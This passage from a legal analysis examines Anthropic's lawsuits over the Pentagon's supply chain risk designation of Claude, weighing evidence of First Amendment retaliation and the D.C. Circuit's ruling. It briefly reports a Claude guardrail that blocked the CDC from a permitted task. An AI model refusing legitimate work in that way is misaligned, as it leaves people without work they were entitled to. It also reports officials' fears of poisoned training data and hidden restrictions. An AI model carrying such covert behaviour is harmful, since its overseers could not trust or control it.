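In his post, Trump called the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs" and said they had made a "DISASTROUS MISTAKE" by trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Department. Hegseth accused the company of "duplicity" and of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about AI. He called Anthropic's stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles" and promised to replace Claude with "a better and more patriotic service."

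Both men used the term "strong-arm." In the March order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin took it to mean public pressure. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, had sworn that the private negotiations were "cordial and amicable," and Michael did not dispute this, so Lin thought the complaint was more likely about what the company had said in public.

That reading is plausible, but a supplier can also strong-arm a customer by withholding something the customer needs. Trump complained that Anthropic wanted the Department to obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution," and Hegseth wrote that the company's real aim was "veto power" over military operations. Both complaints are about the contract. But a dispute over a license term doesn't explain the passages about rhetoric, virtue-signaling and patriotism very well, because those are about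 the company's opinions and how it expressed them.

The secondary boycott is also hard to explain as a procurement decision. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that the boycott had no legal effect. When Lin then asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer replied, "I don't know," Law&Crime reported. An order with no legal effect can still punish or threaten a company by frightening its customers, but it does little to protect a military network.

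There is even less evidence about Trump's reasons. In July, Lin said that she saw nothing in the record that predated his post and addressed whether Anthropic posed a threat, and asked how she could know that he had seen the Department's documents. According to Parloff, Harlow told her to evaluate the post on its face. The government's defense of a permanent ban across all federal agencies therefore rested mostly on the post itself.

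### What changed in February

Lin thought the timing suggested that the government acted because of Anthropic's speech. The company had applied the usage restrictions since the Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025. In June 2025 the Department and the General Services Administration approved Claude for their most sensitive unclassified work. Two Anthropic executives swore that they knew of no official who had ever called its models insecure or compromised, and the Department submitted no evidence to the contrary. Hegseth didn't raise such a concern at the February 24 meeting either. If the restrictions had made Anthropic a potential saboteur, the Department might have raised the concern sooner.

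Harlow made the reverse argument in July. The Department had also known about Anthropic's public statements on AI safety and had kept working with the company. In his view, this showed that speech was not the reason for the break.

Neither argument settles much, because an official can tolerate something for a year and then object to it when circumstances change. The restrictions became a problem once Hegseth decided in January that every AI contract must permit any lawful use. Amodei's opinions may have become one once he publicly applied them to a negotiation with Hegseth's department.

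The February 24 meeting is the government's best evidence on timing. At that meeting, two days before Amodei published his refusal, Hegseth threatened most of the measures that he and Trump took on February 27. Anthropic could have avoided them by signing, and Hegseth had not asked the company to keep quiet. Lin described the meeting in her March order, but she did not explain in her First Amendment analysis how Amodei's statement could have prompted measures that Hegseth had already threatened.

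Anthropic can reasonably answer that the dispute had been in the press for weeks before the meeting, so Hegseth could have been angry about the publicity when he made the threat. Officials also make threats in negotiations that they do not carry out, and he might have only ended the contract of a company that refused quietly. But these points leave the timing ambiguous, because Hegseth posted the day after Amodei's statement and also within minutes of the deadline he had set for signing.

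### Michael's risk memorandum

When Hegseth signed the Section 3252 designation on March 3, he relied on a joint recommendation from the under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer. The two officials found that Anthropic had the "potential" to subvert its product because the company kept "the ability and necessity to continuously update" it. They did not explain why this made Anthropic more dangerous than other software companies, nearly all of which update their products. They attached Michael's memorandum, which gave a fuller explanation.

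Michael wrote that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation." He warned that Anthropic could poison Claude's training data by planting examples that would make the model misbehave later. He also warned that the model could "drift" and get worse as the company added new data. He wrote that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party."

He then said Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an "unacceptable national security threat." By his account, the risk rose when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for an approval role in military operations. He also said that in the last weeks of negotiations Anthropic had exploited the talks for its own public relations and acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press," and that its leadership had questioned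 the use of Claude during active military operations.

The complaint about the press is the most damaging evidence against the government because Michael made it in the official file, not on social media, to explain why the danger had increased. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he cited Anthropic's decision to "publicly spat" with the Department, and public statements by Amodei and others, as reasons to distrust the company. Lin called these passages "direct evidence" of the government's motive.

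She also wrote that the memorandum based the higher risk "principally" on publicity. That seems a little strong, because Michael listed the press as one of four developments, and two of the others were about Anthropic's terms and its alleged demand for an approval role. But the company had to prove only that its speech was a substantial motive, and the memorandum is strong evidence that it was at least that.

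The dates of the government's documents also weaken its case. All the documents it produced to support the designation are from March 2 and 3, several days after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation and called his decision "final." Harlow argued that the March 3 letter, not the February post, was the decision that mattered. On that view, Hegseth announced what he intended to do, and his staff then carried out the review the statute requires.

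The late paperwork makes the review less reliable as evidence of what Hegseth was thinking. Michael's staff could hardly have told him, three days after that post, that they had found no risk. But the delay does not prove that Michael invented his reasons, since he had been negotiating with Anthropic for months and was mostly describing things that had already happened.

Michael was also an odd choice to write the assessment. The Department's regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering. He said his office had taken over AI supply chain assessments after reorganizations in 2025. Lin found that this probably broke the regulations. Michael also had a personal stake in whether Anthropic was judged hostile. He had led the talks that had just failed. He had also called Amodei a "liar" with a "God-complex" on X,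 according to The Information, a technology news site.

The file also contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, although Hegseth told six congressional committees in identical letters that none was reasonably available. An official who mainly wanted to reduce a technical risk would probably have considered alternatives such as more testing of new versions of Claude or a contract clause about hidden restrictions. The lack of any such alternative in the file suggests that Hegseth's staff were not looking for the least intrusive measure that would work.

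### Negotiations with a supposed saboteur

On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation and before Anthropic had received it, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft of the usage terms. He thanked Amodei for replying quickly and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The remaining disagreement was over a prepositional phrase. Lin found it "exceedingly difficult" to reconcile this email with Michael's memorandum from two days earlier.

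Minutes later, The Information published a 1,600-word memo that Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff on February 27. Semafor reported that Amodei railed against OpenAI and called Trump a petty dictator in the memo, and that it had enraged the administration and encouraged officials to carry out the threat. Amodei had also told employees that the public and the media "see us as the heroes" and that Anthropic's app was second in the App Store. The D.C. Circuit quoted that line in its April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Eugene Volokh's law blog, reprinted.

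The leak cannot explain why Hegseth signed the designation, because he had signed it the day before. It might explain why the Department delivered the letters that evening instead of continuing to negotiate. If so, that would help Anthropic, because a company's criticism of the president and his policies is speech on a public matter even when its chief executive expects only employees to read it. But Semafor relied on unnamed sources, and Lin did not need the leak to reach her conclusion.

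If the leaked memo was the hostile internal directive that Harlow cited in July, the Department could not have relied on it when it made the designation unless someone there had seen it before it leaked.

On March 5, Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the two sides had been having "productive conversations" about continuing to work together or arranging a smooth transition. According to Fortune (2026), Michael responded on X that there was no active negotiation. Both statements could be true if the Department had ended the talks after the leak.

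Lin saw a similar inconsistency in Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. The inconsistency is only partial, because an official might consider Claude indispensable and therefore worry about depending on a company that could restrict it. But forcing Anthropic to supply Claude would have done nothing to prevent sabotage and, if anything, would have given the company more reason to sabotage the product.

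The six-month phaseout raised the same doubt. On CNBC, Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Michael why the Department was still using Claude in Iran if it was a genuine supply chain risk, and whether the designation was part of what some people saw as a "political shakedown." Michael insisted that the designation was not punitive and that removing Claude would take time, Gizmodo reported. That is a fair explanation for the delay, because the military had built Claude into classified systems, and removing it overnight during a war could have been more dangerous than leaving it in.

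Together, the email, the Defense Production Act threat and the phaseout are good evidence that officials did not really expect Anthropic to sabotage Claude, but weaker evidence that they were retaliating for its speech. An official who offers a deal to a company he has just designated, or threatens it with whatever power is available, may simply want the deal. The D.C. Circuit later accepted that the Department acted because Anthropic had refused the term.

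The public posts fit the leverage theory less well. A negotiator applying pressure normally gives the other side a way to end it, but Trump wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, and Hegseth offered the company no way to reverse his decision. Both men may have been bluffing, and Michael evidently thought he could still negotiate. But on their face, the posts describe a punishment for something Anthropic had already done.

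### Opacity and privileged access

The government's security argument begins with a real difference between AI models and ordinary weapons. Harlow told Lin that the Department could take a rifle apart to check that it was built to specification, but could not "peek beneath the hood" of a model so large and opaque. The model also needed regular updates, and with each one, he said, officials had to wonder whether Anthropic had slipped in a new guardrail, a restriction on what the model will do.

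Lin asked whether that was so different from drones, since a manufacturer could hide a self-destruct component in any shipment. Harlow thought AI was different even from traditional software, and he seems right. Engineers can read conventional code line by line, but a model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote individually. Testers can run a model on thousands of tasks and still miss a behavior that only an unusual request would trigger.

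Michael's concern about "privileged access" was partly that Anthropic, after delivering a model, might make its software stop working or alter its guardrails without the Department's consent. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered in a sworn statement that this was technically impossible. Other contractors ran Claude for the Department on classified cloud systems with no connection to outside networks. Ramasamy said that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model there, and that the model did not change or degrade by itself.

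Michael did not dispute this statement in the declaration he filed after receiving it. In March, the government's lawyer told Lin that he knew of no ability Anthropic had to update Claude without the Department's consent, and that the Department was conducting an audit to determine whether such a risk existed. Hegseth had formally declared three weeks earlier that the risk existed. Anthropic later repeated in Washington that it had no "kill switch" and could not see the deployed model, and that the Department could test models first, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

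Ramasamy's evidence settles the concern about remote interference, but not the concern about what Anthropic might build into Claude before delivery. On the second concern, Anthropic replied that the Department had tested updates to Claude extensively before deploying them in June and November 2025. Mongan added in July that every frontier AI developer has privileged access to an opaque product. If privileged access and opacity justified a designation, Hegseth could have designated OpenAI and Google as well.

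Harlow did not really contest this. He agreed that the Department needed "articulable facts" about Anthropic in particular, but said the combination mattered more than any single fact. TechSpot's *Judge strikes down Anthropic blacklist, says government retaliated over Pentagon criticism* quoted him as wanting vendors that would be "forthright and honest with the department." But Anthropic had been forthright with the Department about exactly which uses it would not permit, and it then made those limits public.

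### The approval calls, the operation and the CDC

During the case, Michael narrowed his claim that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations. In his final declaration, he said he meant only what Anthropic's leaders had said at the December 4 meeting about calling the company for exceptions. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond its two restrictions.

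If Michael's account of that meeting is accurate, though, the military had a legitimate complaint. A commander who had to call a software company during an attack could lose critical time. That is a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms and buy another product, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would secretly damage the product it had sold. If anything, the offer to take calls is evidence of openness.

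The government's most specific allegation concerned a question an Anthropic executive had asked about an operation. Michael first wrote that Anthropic's "leadership" had questioned the use of its technology. He later explained that one executive, whom he did not name, had made a comment to a company that supplied the Department with operational software. In July, Harlow would not tell Lin in open court what the executive had asked, because the question concerned ongoing military operations. He said the question was about whether it was proper to use Claude in those operations, and that it had also alarmed the prime contractor.

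Lin wondered whether the executive might only have asked if using Claude in that situation was a good idea, which could be a sensible technical question. Harlow said the record ruled this out. He argued that no company executive should ask how or why the military was using its product, and that the question showed the kind of moral judgment he feared Anthropic might build into a future model.

Mongan was willing to assume that the government's account was correct. Even so, he said, one executive had asked a third party a question, and nobody at Anthropic had done anything to interfere. Amodei had also assured Hegseth in person that the company had no interest in interfering with operations. This is a persuasive answer to the concern about sabotage by Anthropic, but a less persuasive one about the officials' motive. An officer who heard that a supplier was asking awkward questions about a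 live operation might sincerely trust it less, even if no reasonable person would call the supplier an enemy. Of the reasons specific to Anthropic, the executive's question has the least to do with the press, so it probably gives the government its best argument that something besides publicity changed officials' minds.

Harlow raised the last example in his rebuttal, after forgetting to mention it earlier. A guardrail had blocked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using Claude for a permitted task. The Department feared the same thing could happen when soldiers' or civilians' lives were at stake. Lin pointed out that the CDC had been using the commercial version. Mongan replied that all AI models have guardrails, and that Anthropic had built a separate government model to avoid this problem.

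The CDC example shows that a restriction can unintentionally interfere with legitimate work. It supports careful testing and a preference for models that refuse less often. But Anthropic had not hidden the guardrail to harm the CDC, and the agency was not using the product the Department had bought. It is unclear how much the incident influenced Hegseth, because Lin did not mention it when she described Michael's memorandum in March.

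### Whether the rationale shifted

Mongan argued that the government had changed its story. In March it had emphasized what Anthropic might do to a deployed model. A filing that month warned that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology," according to an AFP report in The News, a Pakistani newspaper. After the company showed that it had no access after deployment, he said, the government began to emphasize what Anthropic might build into a model before deployment. Courts often treat shifting explanations as evidence of pretext.

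The government's emphasis changed, but its later rationale, a worry about what Anthropic puts into Claude, was public before the company sued. Michael had written about poisoned training data and hidden biases on March 2. That Friday, two days after the leak, he said on the *All-In* podcast that he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model that had a "policy bias," though Boeing could use it for commercial jets, Semafor reported.

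Michael's remark creates another problem for the government, however. He attributed the bias to Anthropic's "constitution," the written principles it uses in training, and to "their culture, their people." A customer may reasonably care how a supplier's values affect the product. But if the evidence of danger is mainly that people at Anthropic hold certain opinions, the security rationale begins to look like the motive that the First Amendment forbids.

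### Deference and pretext

Judges generally defer to the executive branch on national security because officials have expertise and access to intelligence that courts lack, and voters can hold them responsible for mistakes. Harlow asked Lin to defer to the Department because Hegseth bore ultimate responsibility for protecting its systems. How much this should have helped the government depends on the question. Officials know more than a judge about how dangerous a hidden guardrail might be in combat, but they have no special expertise in whether Hegseth was angry about a press statement, and courts regularly decide questions of motive.

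The two subjects are hard to separate in practice. An official can always describe some danger, so a judge who accepts every prediction of danger will rarely find a pretext. But if the judge examines the prediction too strictly, they may mistake a poor decision for a dishonest one.

Lin took her standard from *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where Americans wanted to teach two designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court let the government criminalize this training, deferring to its judgment that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence. But Lin relied on Chief Justice Roberts's statement in the opinion that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role." Because the government won that case and nobody there claimed that officials were hiding their real reason,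 it supports her power to review the evidence more than it supports any particular conclusion.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is more useful on pretext. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he wanted to ask about citizenship on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question since taking office and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it. Roberts concluded that the explanation was contrived, and the Court sent the decision back. Lin quoted the case in March when she found that the evidence about Anthropic told "a story that does not match the explanation."

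The Court did not have to decide what Ross's real reason was, because a contrived explanation was enough to make his decision unlawful under the Administrative Procedure Act. Lin could use the same reasoning for Anthropic's claim under that law, but for the retaliation claim she also had to find that the concealed reason was Anthropic's speech. The email and the Defense Production Act threat were mainly evidence that the government's explanation was contrived, while the posts and Michael's complaints about the press were also evidence that the real reason was speech.

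The most helpful precedent for the government may be *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which Lin did not cite in March. The Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries, although he had called for a ban on Muslims during his campaign. The Court considered those statements but asked only whether the policy could reasonably rest on something other than religious hostility. Under that test, the opacity of AI models might have been enough to save the designation. But a retaliation claim depends on the official's actual motive, and *Hawaii* was about admitting foreigners to the country, where presidents get exceptional latitude. The Court also stressed that several agencies had reviewed the travel policy before Trump adopted it, whereas here the review came after the announcement.

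Deference also matters because officials can be sincerely wrong. Michael may have believed on March 2 that Anthropic could remotely switch off Claude on a classified network. If so, Ramasamy's statement proved him wrong without showing that he was dishonest. Lin noted that Anthropic could have cleared up the misunderstanding if the Department had given it notice. Michael had been talking to the company for months and apparently never asked. That is some evidence that the answer did not matter to him, though a busy official who had lost patience might not have asked either.

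### Lin's findings in March and August

In a preliminary ruling on March 26, Lin wrote that the government's measures "leave little question" that Anthropic's public rejection of the Department's request had prompted them. She called the case "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation." The government's lawyer had suggested at the hearing that Anthropic showed subversive tendencies by questioning the use of its technology, raising concerns and criticizing the Department in the press. Lin replied that nothing in the statute supported the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could become a potential adversary by disagreeing with the government. On the Administrative Procedure Act claim, she also found a strong suggestion that the official reasons were a pretext for retaliation.

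In August, Lin made these findings final. She found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models on national security systems and that its technology was "no riskier to the national security" than any other black-box AI model, MeriTalk reported. The Department had argued that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, citing the company's hostility in the press. Lin answered that neither the Constitution nor the statute let the government impose sweeping penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views."

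The word "principally" allows for other motives. Lin did not have to find that Hegseth cared only about the press, because the government had the burden of proving the same-decision defense. Even if everything Harlow said about opaque models, the executive's question and the CDC were true, it would be hard to explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude.

She reached these conclusions without hearing Hegseth or Michael testify at a trial. The Daily Journal reported that she called the record undisputed. The government had chosen to rely on its documents, and Michael had passed up several chances to contradict Anthropic's witnesses. A trial might have produced better evidence of sincere distrust, but it might also have exposed Michael to cross-examination about his March 4 email.

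### Mythos

Officials' later interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities, gave Lin another reason to doubt the government. Before the July hearing, she asked whether agencies doing national security work had expanded their use of Claude, including Mythos. Harlow objected that the answer was confidential and that anything officials did after March was outside the record. Lin, a former prosecutor, replied that people's later actions sometimes reveal what they intended earlier. Harlow said he was not authorized to answer that day and asked for a week to prepare a response.

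Lin still used the point in August, writing that "even now" the government was discussing collaboration on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts," and that none of its behavior was consistent with "a genuine fear" that Anthropic would poison its software. The Washington Times (2026) reported that she also cited the fact that Hegseth had kept pursuing a contract with the company while he was carrying out the ban.

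The Mythos evidence is probably the weakest part of her reasoning about motive. The officials interested in Mythos in the summer may not have been the ones who distrusted Anthropic in February. An agency might also want a powerful tool for finding software flaws but not want the same company's model helping to plan military operations, especially if it could keep the tool away from weapons systems. The government also still had some worries about Anthropic's models. TechSpot reported that the company had released Mythos and another model, Fable, under a June agreement with the administration after a shutdown over security concerns.

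Even so, the discussions are awkward for the government because Michael had described Anthropic as a hostile company that might plant hidden functions in its models. If he was right, a cybersecurity model would be one of the worst things to accept from it. An interest in Mythos is consistent with the more modest claim that Anthropic was a difficult supplier with unacceptable terms, but that claim is much closer to an ordinary contract dispute.

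### Criticism of the findings

Michael called the March ruling "a disgrace" and claimed it contained "dozens of factual errors," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. His criticism is hard to believe on the points that mattered most, because he did not dispute in his sworn declarations in the case that the negotiations were cordial or that Anthropic had no control over Claude after deployment.

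In April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche gave a calmer account of the government's motive. He wrote on X that the military needed full access to Anthropic's models if they were part of its sensitive systems, and that operational control belonged to the commander in chief and the Department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, 2026). This is probably the most believable version of the government's case. It does not depend on the belief that Anthropic was planning sabotage, but it is an argument for choosing a different supplier.

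Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, made the best argument against Lin's August ruling. He agreed that officials could not end judicial review just by invoking national security, but argued that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. Lin had put great weight on the lack of evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. But Hegseth could have been worried about depending on a supplier with its own rules even if he didn't expect sabotage, so the lack of evidence does not show that he was lying about his concern.

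This is a good point about sincerity, and the institute made a similar case in the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. It helps the government less with the Section 3252 designation, because Congress wrote that statute about adversaries who sabotage or subvert military systems. Hegseth signed a finding under it, and Michael supported the finding with warnings about malicious intent and poisoned data. If their real concern was the innocent one Thayer describes, they still gave Lin a different reason from the one they acted on. She would then have had to decide whether the more alarming reason was an exaggeration of a real worry or a cover for anger at Amodei. The most telling evidence on that question is still Michael's own complaint about the press.

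## Why the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim

The D.C. Circuit also had Michael's memorandum, but on September 25 its majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the Section 4713 designation. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that the Department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term. Judge Henderson dissented only on the statute and did not decide the First Amendment claim, so the 2–1 vote does not reflect a split over speech.

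### From the stay order to the May argument

The same three judges had handled the case since the spring. In the D.C. Circuit's April 8 order, they decided the motion for a stay on the balance of harms. They called Anthropic's challenges "substantial" and the legal issues "novel and difficult," but did not decide whether Anthropic would probably win, which is part of the test for a stay, as it is for a preliminary injunction.

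The D.C. Circuit treated the speech claim as mostly a claim about money. Anthropic said that retaliation was still harming it, but the judges replied that it had not shown that the designation had chilled its speech during the litigation. They did not mention *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), in which Justice William Brennan wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury. Even so, Anthropic would have had trouble arguing that the designation had silenced it, because Amodei had kept talking to the press. His continued speech does not defeat the retaliation claim itself, which depends on how an ordinary speaker would react.

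To explain why a stay would burden the military, the judges also noted that Amodei had publicly called the Department's statements about the dispute "completely false" and "just straight up lies." Making two parties work together after their relationship has broken down is a real burden. But the judges were treating a supplier's public criticism of the Department as a reason to leave the designation in force, which is close to the retaliation Anthropic alleged.

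The judges also wrote that the "impetus for the determination" was Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses. They had said they were not deciding the merits, so the sentence may have been only background, but in it they adopted the government's account of the cause more than five months before Katsas made that account a holding. No judge wrote separately to object. In its opening brief, due two weeks later, Anthropic stated that the disagreement over contract terms had driven the designation, which did not help its claim.

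The judges told the parties to address whether the statute gave the court jurisdiction, whether the government had actually taken a procurement action against Anthropic, and whether the company could affect its models before or after delivering them. None of these questions was about speech. The first two were about whether the case had come too early, which probably explains why Anthropic filed a second petition in June, after the Department reaffirmed the designation. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) called the new petition "protective." The court combined the two petitions on June 24.

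At the argument on May 19, Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's judgment about risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Rao called it "a fundamental black box." Henderson called the Department's actions a "spectacular overreach." In *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, Whitford (2026) considered the questioning otherwise even-handed. Katsas and Rao's remarks concerned the danger from Claude, and their opinion gives that danger much more weight than Hegseth's anger.

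### The majority's account of the cause

Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the designation was serious enough to support a claim. His reasoning on causation, as Reason reprinted it, has five steps:

1. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, but the Department took no action against it in 2024 or 2025. It gave the company a share of a large AI contract instead, and tried to expand the relationship.
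2. In January 2026 Amodei published his long essay calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies, and the Department went on negotiating.
3. The Department acted only when the negotiations failed. Hegseth demanded the term on February 24, Amodei refused on February 26, Hegseth announced the exclusion on February 27, and he signed the formal determination on March 3.
4. Hegseth's post, despite its insults, was about the refusal.
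5. The refusal therefore caused the exclusion, and the First Amendment did not oblige the Department to keep a supplier that it considered a security risk.

The last step assumes that refusing the term was not itself protected speech.

The first two steps in the timeline resemble Harlow's argument in San Francisco, and they are good evidence that officials were not punishing the company for its general views on AI safety. The January essay is stronger evidence than the earlier history, because by then the Department already wanted the "all lawful uses" term and had a reason to resent anyone arguing publicly for limits.

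But this inference depends on treating Anthropic's speech as unchanged. Katsas described that speech as advocacy for "the safe and appropriate use of AI products." In the introduction to his opinion, he described it more narrowly as "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology." On either description, the speech did not change in February, so a change in speech could not explain the change in the Department's behavior.

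On February 26, Amodei publicly described the Department's demands and explained why he thought they were wrong. Katsas listed that statement in his timeline as "a final, public refusal," which treats it as a step in the negotiation. Anthropic's best argument was that officials were angry because the refusal was public. The sequence of events cannot show whether that was the reason, because Amodei refused the demands and criticized the Department in the same document.

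Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a website that covers AI, reports that the majority took most of the Department's stated reasons from Michael's memorandum. Yet in the reasoning that Reason reprinted, Katsas did not discuss Michael's complaint that Anthropic had become hostile "through the press." He could have answered, for example, that Michael mentioned the press only as a sign that the relationship had broken down, or that one complaint could not outweigh the rest of the record. Without some such answer, his statement that he could see no causal connection is hard to accept.

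The executive's question about a military operation gave Katsas better support. The government would not describe the operation in open court in San Francisco, but the D.C. Circuit's opinion gives more detail. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. According to media reports that Anthropic itself put into the record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology on January 3, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

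The Department used Anthropic's question to a contractor as evidence of what the company might do to a product in the middle of an operation. The First Amendment generally allows that use, even though the question was speech in the ordinary sense. The episode also gave officials a reason to distrust Anthropic before most of the public quarrel.

**Hegseth's post.** Katsas's first answer to the insults was that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis for judging the lawfulness" of executive action. This is sensible for most disputes over agency decisions, because judges review the formal decision and the reasons in the file, and politicians exaggerate on social media. A retaliation claim is different because the plaintiff must prove the official's motive, and the official's own explanation on the day is normally among the best evidence of it.

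His second answer was that the post, read as a whole, was about the contract. He cited Hegseth's line about a "textbook case of how not to do business," his demand for "full, unrestricted access" to the models, and his complaint about "veto power." The quotations are fair, and Hegseth does repeatedly return to the company's terms.

The full sentence is less helpful to the government. In the post, as reproduced in Anthropic's petition, Hegseth wrote that the company had delivered "a master class in arrogance and betrayal as well as" the textbook case. Elsewhere he mixed the two subjects in one phrase, attacking "the Terms of Service of Anthropic's defective altruism." A reader can take this as abuse from a customer angry that he did not get what he wanted, which is roughly how Katsas took it. It is also consistent with anger at both the terms and the preaching.

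The two answers are also in some tension. Katsas gave the post little weight when Anthropic relied on it, then quoted it to support the government's account. A judge may argue in the alternative, and he introduced the second answer with "in any event." But if the post is good evidence that Hegseth cared about the contract, it is also evidence of the other concerns he expressed in it.

Katsas wrote that the Department removed Anthropic "not because of its advocacy, but because" it refused the term, although under *Mt. Healthy* both can be causes. His finding implies that the Department would have designated a company that refused quietly, but he did not examine that possibility directly, and Anthropic had not pressed him to in its opening brief.

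### How the speech holding depends on the statute

Katsas held that Section 4713 covered what Anthropic did, which removed a potential weakness in the government's explanation. The statute deals with threats to the supply chain, and refusing a contract term is an ordinary commercial act. If Congress had not given Hegseth the power to designate a company for such a refusal, retaliation would have been an obvious possible explanation for his use of the statute.

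Katsas relied on the word "manipulate." The statutory definition, which the D.C. Circuit quoted in full, covers manipulating how a product is designed or works so as to "deny" people the use of it. Anthropic's training leads Claude to decline some tasks, and the company has also blocked it from others, such as helping to make biological weapons. In his view, a company that trains a model to decline tasks is manipulating the model's design, and when the model declines a user's task, that user has been denied its function.

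Katsas credited Anthropic with "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." It also made no difference that Anthropic could not reach into a classified network and switch Claude off. The Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," he wrote. It would need new versions, and Anthropic would decide how to train each of them.

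On this reading, Congress allowed officials to use the statute to designate a supplier because it insists on its own restrictions. Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions is then a security reason for the designation as well as a commercial one, and there is no obvious mismatch between Hegseth's stated reason and the power he used.

The argument has a gap. The contract term would have changed what the Department was allowed to do with Claude, while the risk Katsas identified comes from training. Anthropic would have kept training Claude to decline some tasks even if it had signed, and the Department's other AI suppliers train their models to do the same. Anthropic's refusal to sign makes it more dangerous than those suppliers only if the refusal is evidence of how it would use its control over future versions. In the excerpts in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department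 of War Rejected* (2026), Katsas made roughly that connection when he wrote that a dispute over the restrictions had left the Department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended."

The broad reading of the statute makes the designation a judgment about trust. Anything that made officials trust Anthropic less could therefore have contributed to it, including Amodei's statements to the press, which Michael had given as one reason for his distrust. The broad reading explains why Hegseth was allowed to act on the refusal, but it doesn't rule out that the criticism also influenced him.

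The procedural rulings matter less for the speech claim. Section 4713 requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to a slow review of every way every contractor might use Claude. In San Francisco, Lin had counted the government's failure to discuss alternatives against it.

Katsas also held that any mistake in skipping advance notice was harmless. The Department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, the company had replied, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider. This exchange also satisfied due process, because the need to act quickly justified hearing from the company after the exclusion rather than before.

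The Washington case therefore included a decision Hegseth made after reading Anthropic's side, which the early San Francisco record lacked. Ignorance about how Claude works on classified networks could no longer explain the designation. But if Hegseth was retaliating in March, letting the company object in the spring would not have cured the retaliation.

Katsas closed by warning that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation, and that a model with too few might pick the wrong targets. He wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance these risks. Anthropic's retaliation claim did not require a court to make that decision, because Anthropic accepted that the Department could choose a supplier with fewer restrictions.

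### Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed with the majority about the meaning of "manipulate." She wrote that the majority used the word in the sense of manipulating a doorknob by turning it, whatever the purpose. She thought Congress meant intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception, as Anthropic had argued. She accepted that the word could have either meaning and relied on the words around it. The phrase "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and judges usually assume that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind.

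The law's text gives the majority's reading some support, but Henderson's reading fits the law's purpose better. Congress wrote "maliciously" before one verb in the list and left it out before "manipulate," which could mean that it required malice only for that one verb. "Extract data" does not have to involve bad motives either. But Henderson noted that Congress passed the law after intelligence agencies called for legislation, and *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports her view that the law's history concerns hostile states. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

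She also wrote that, under the majority's rule, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." She concluded that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

Henderson was describing the limits of the statute, though the phrase sounds sympathetic to the retaliation claim. She would have set the designation aside because Hegseth had no power to make it, so she did not need to decide whether he had made it to punish speech. The Clearinghouse's case history appears to reverse her position by describing her as arguing that Anthropic fell within the act. She dissented because she thought it did not.

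Her dissent still indirectly weakens the majority's First Amendment reasoning. If she is right about the statute, the refusal was not a lawful ground for a designation, and the government loses its most innocent explanation for using this power. Even then, Anthropic would have to connect the designation to its speech, because Hegseth could have misused the statute just to win a contract dispute.

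### The petition for rehearing

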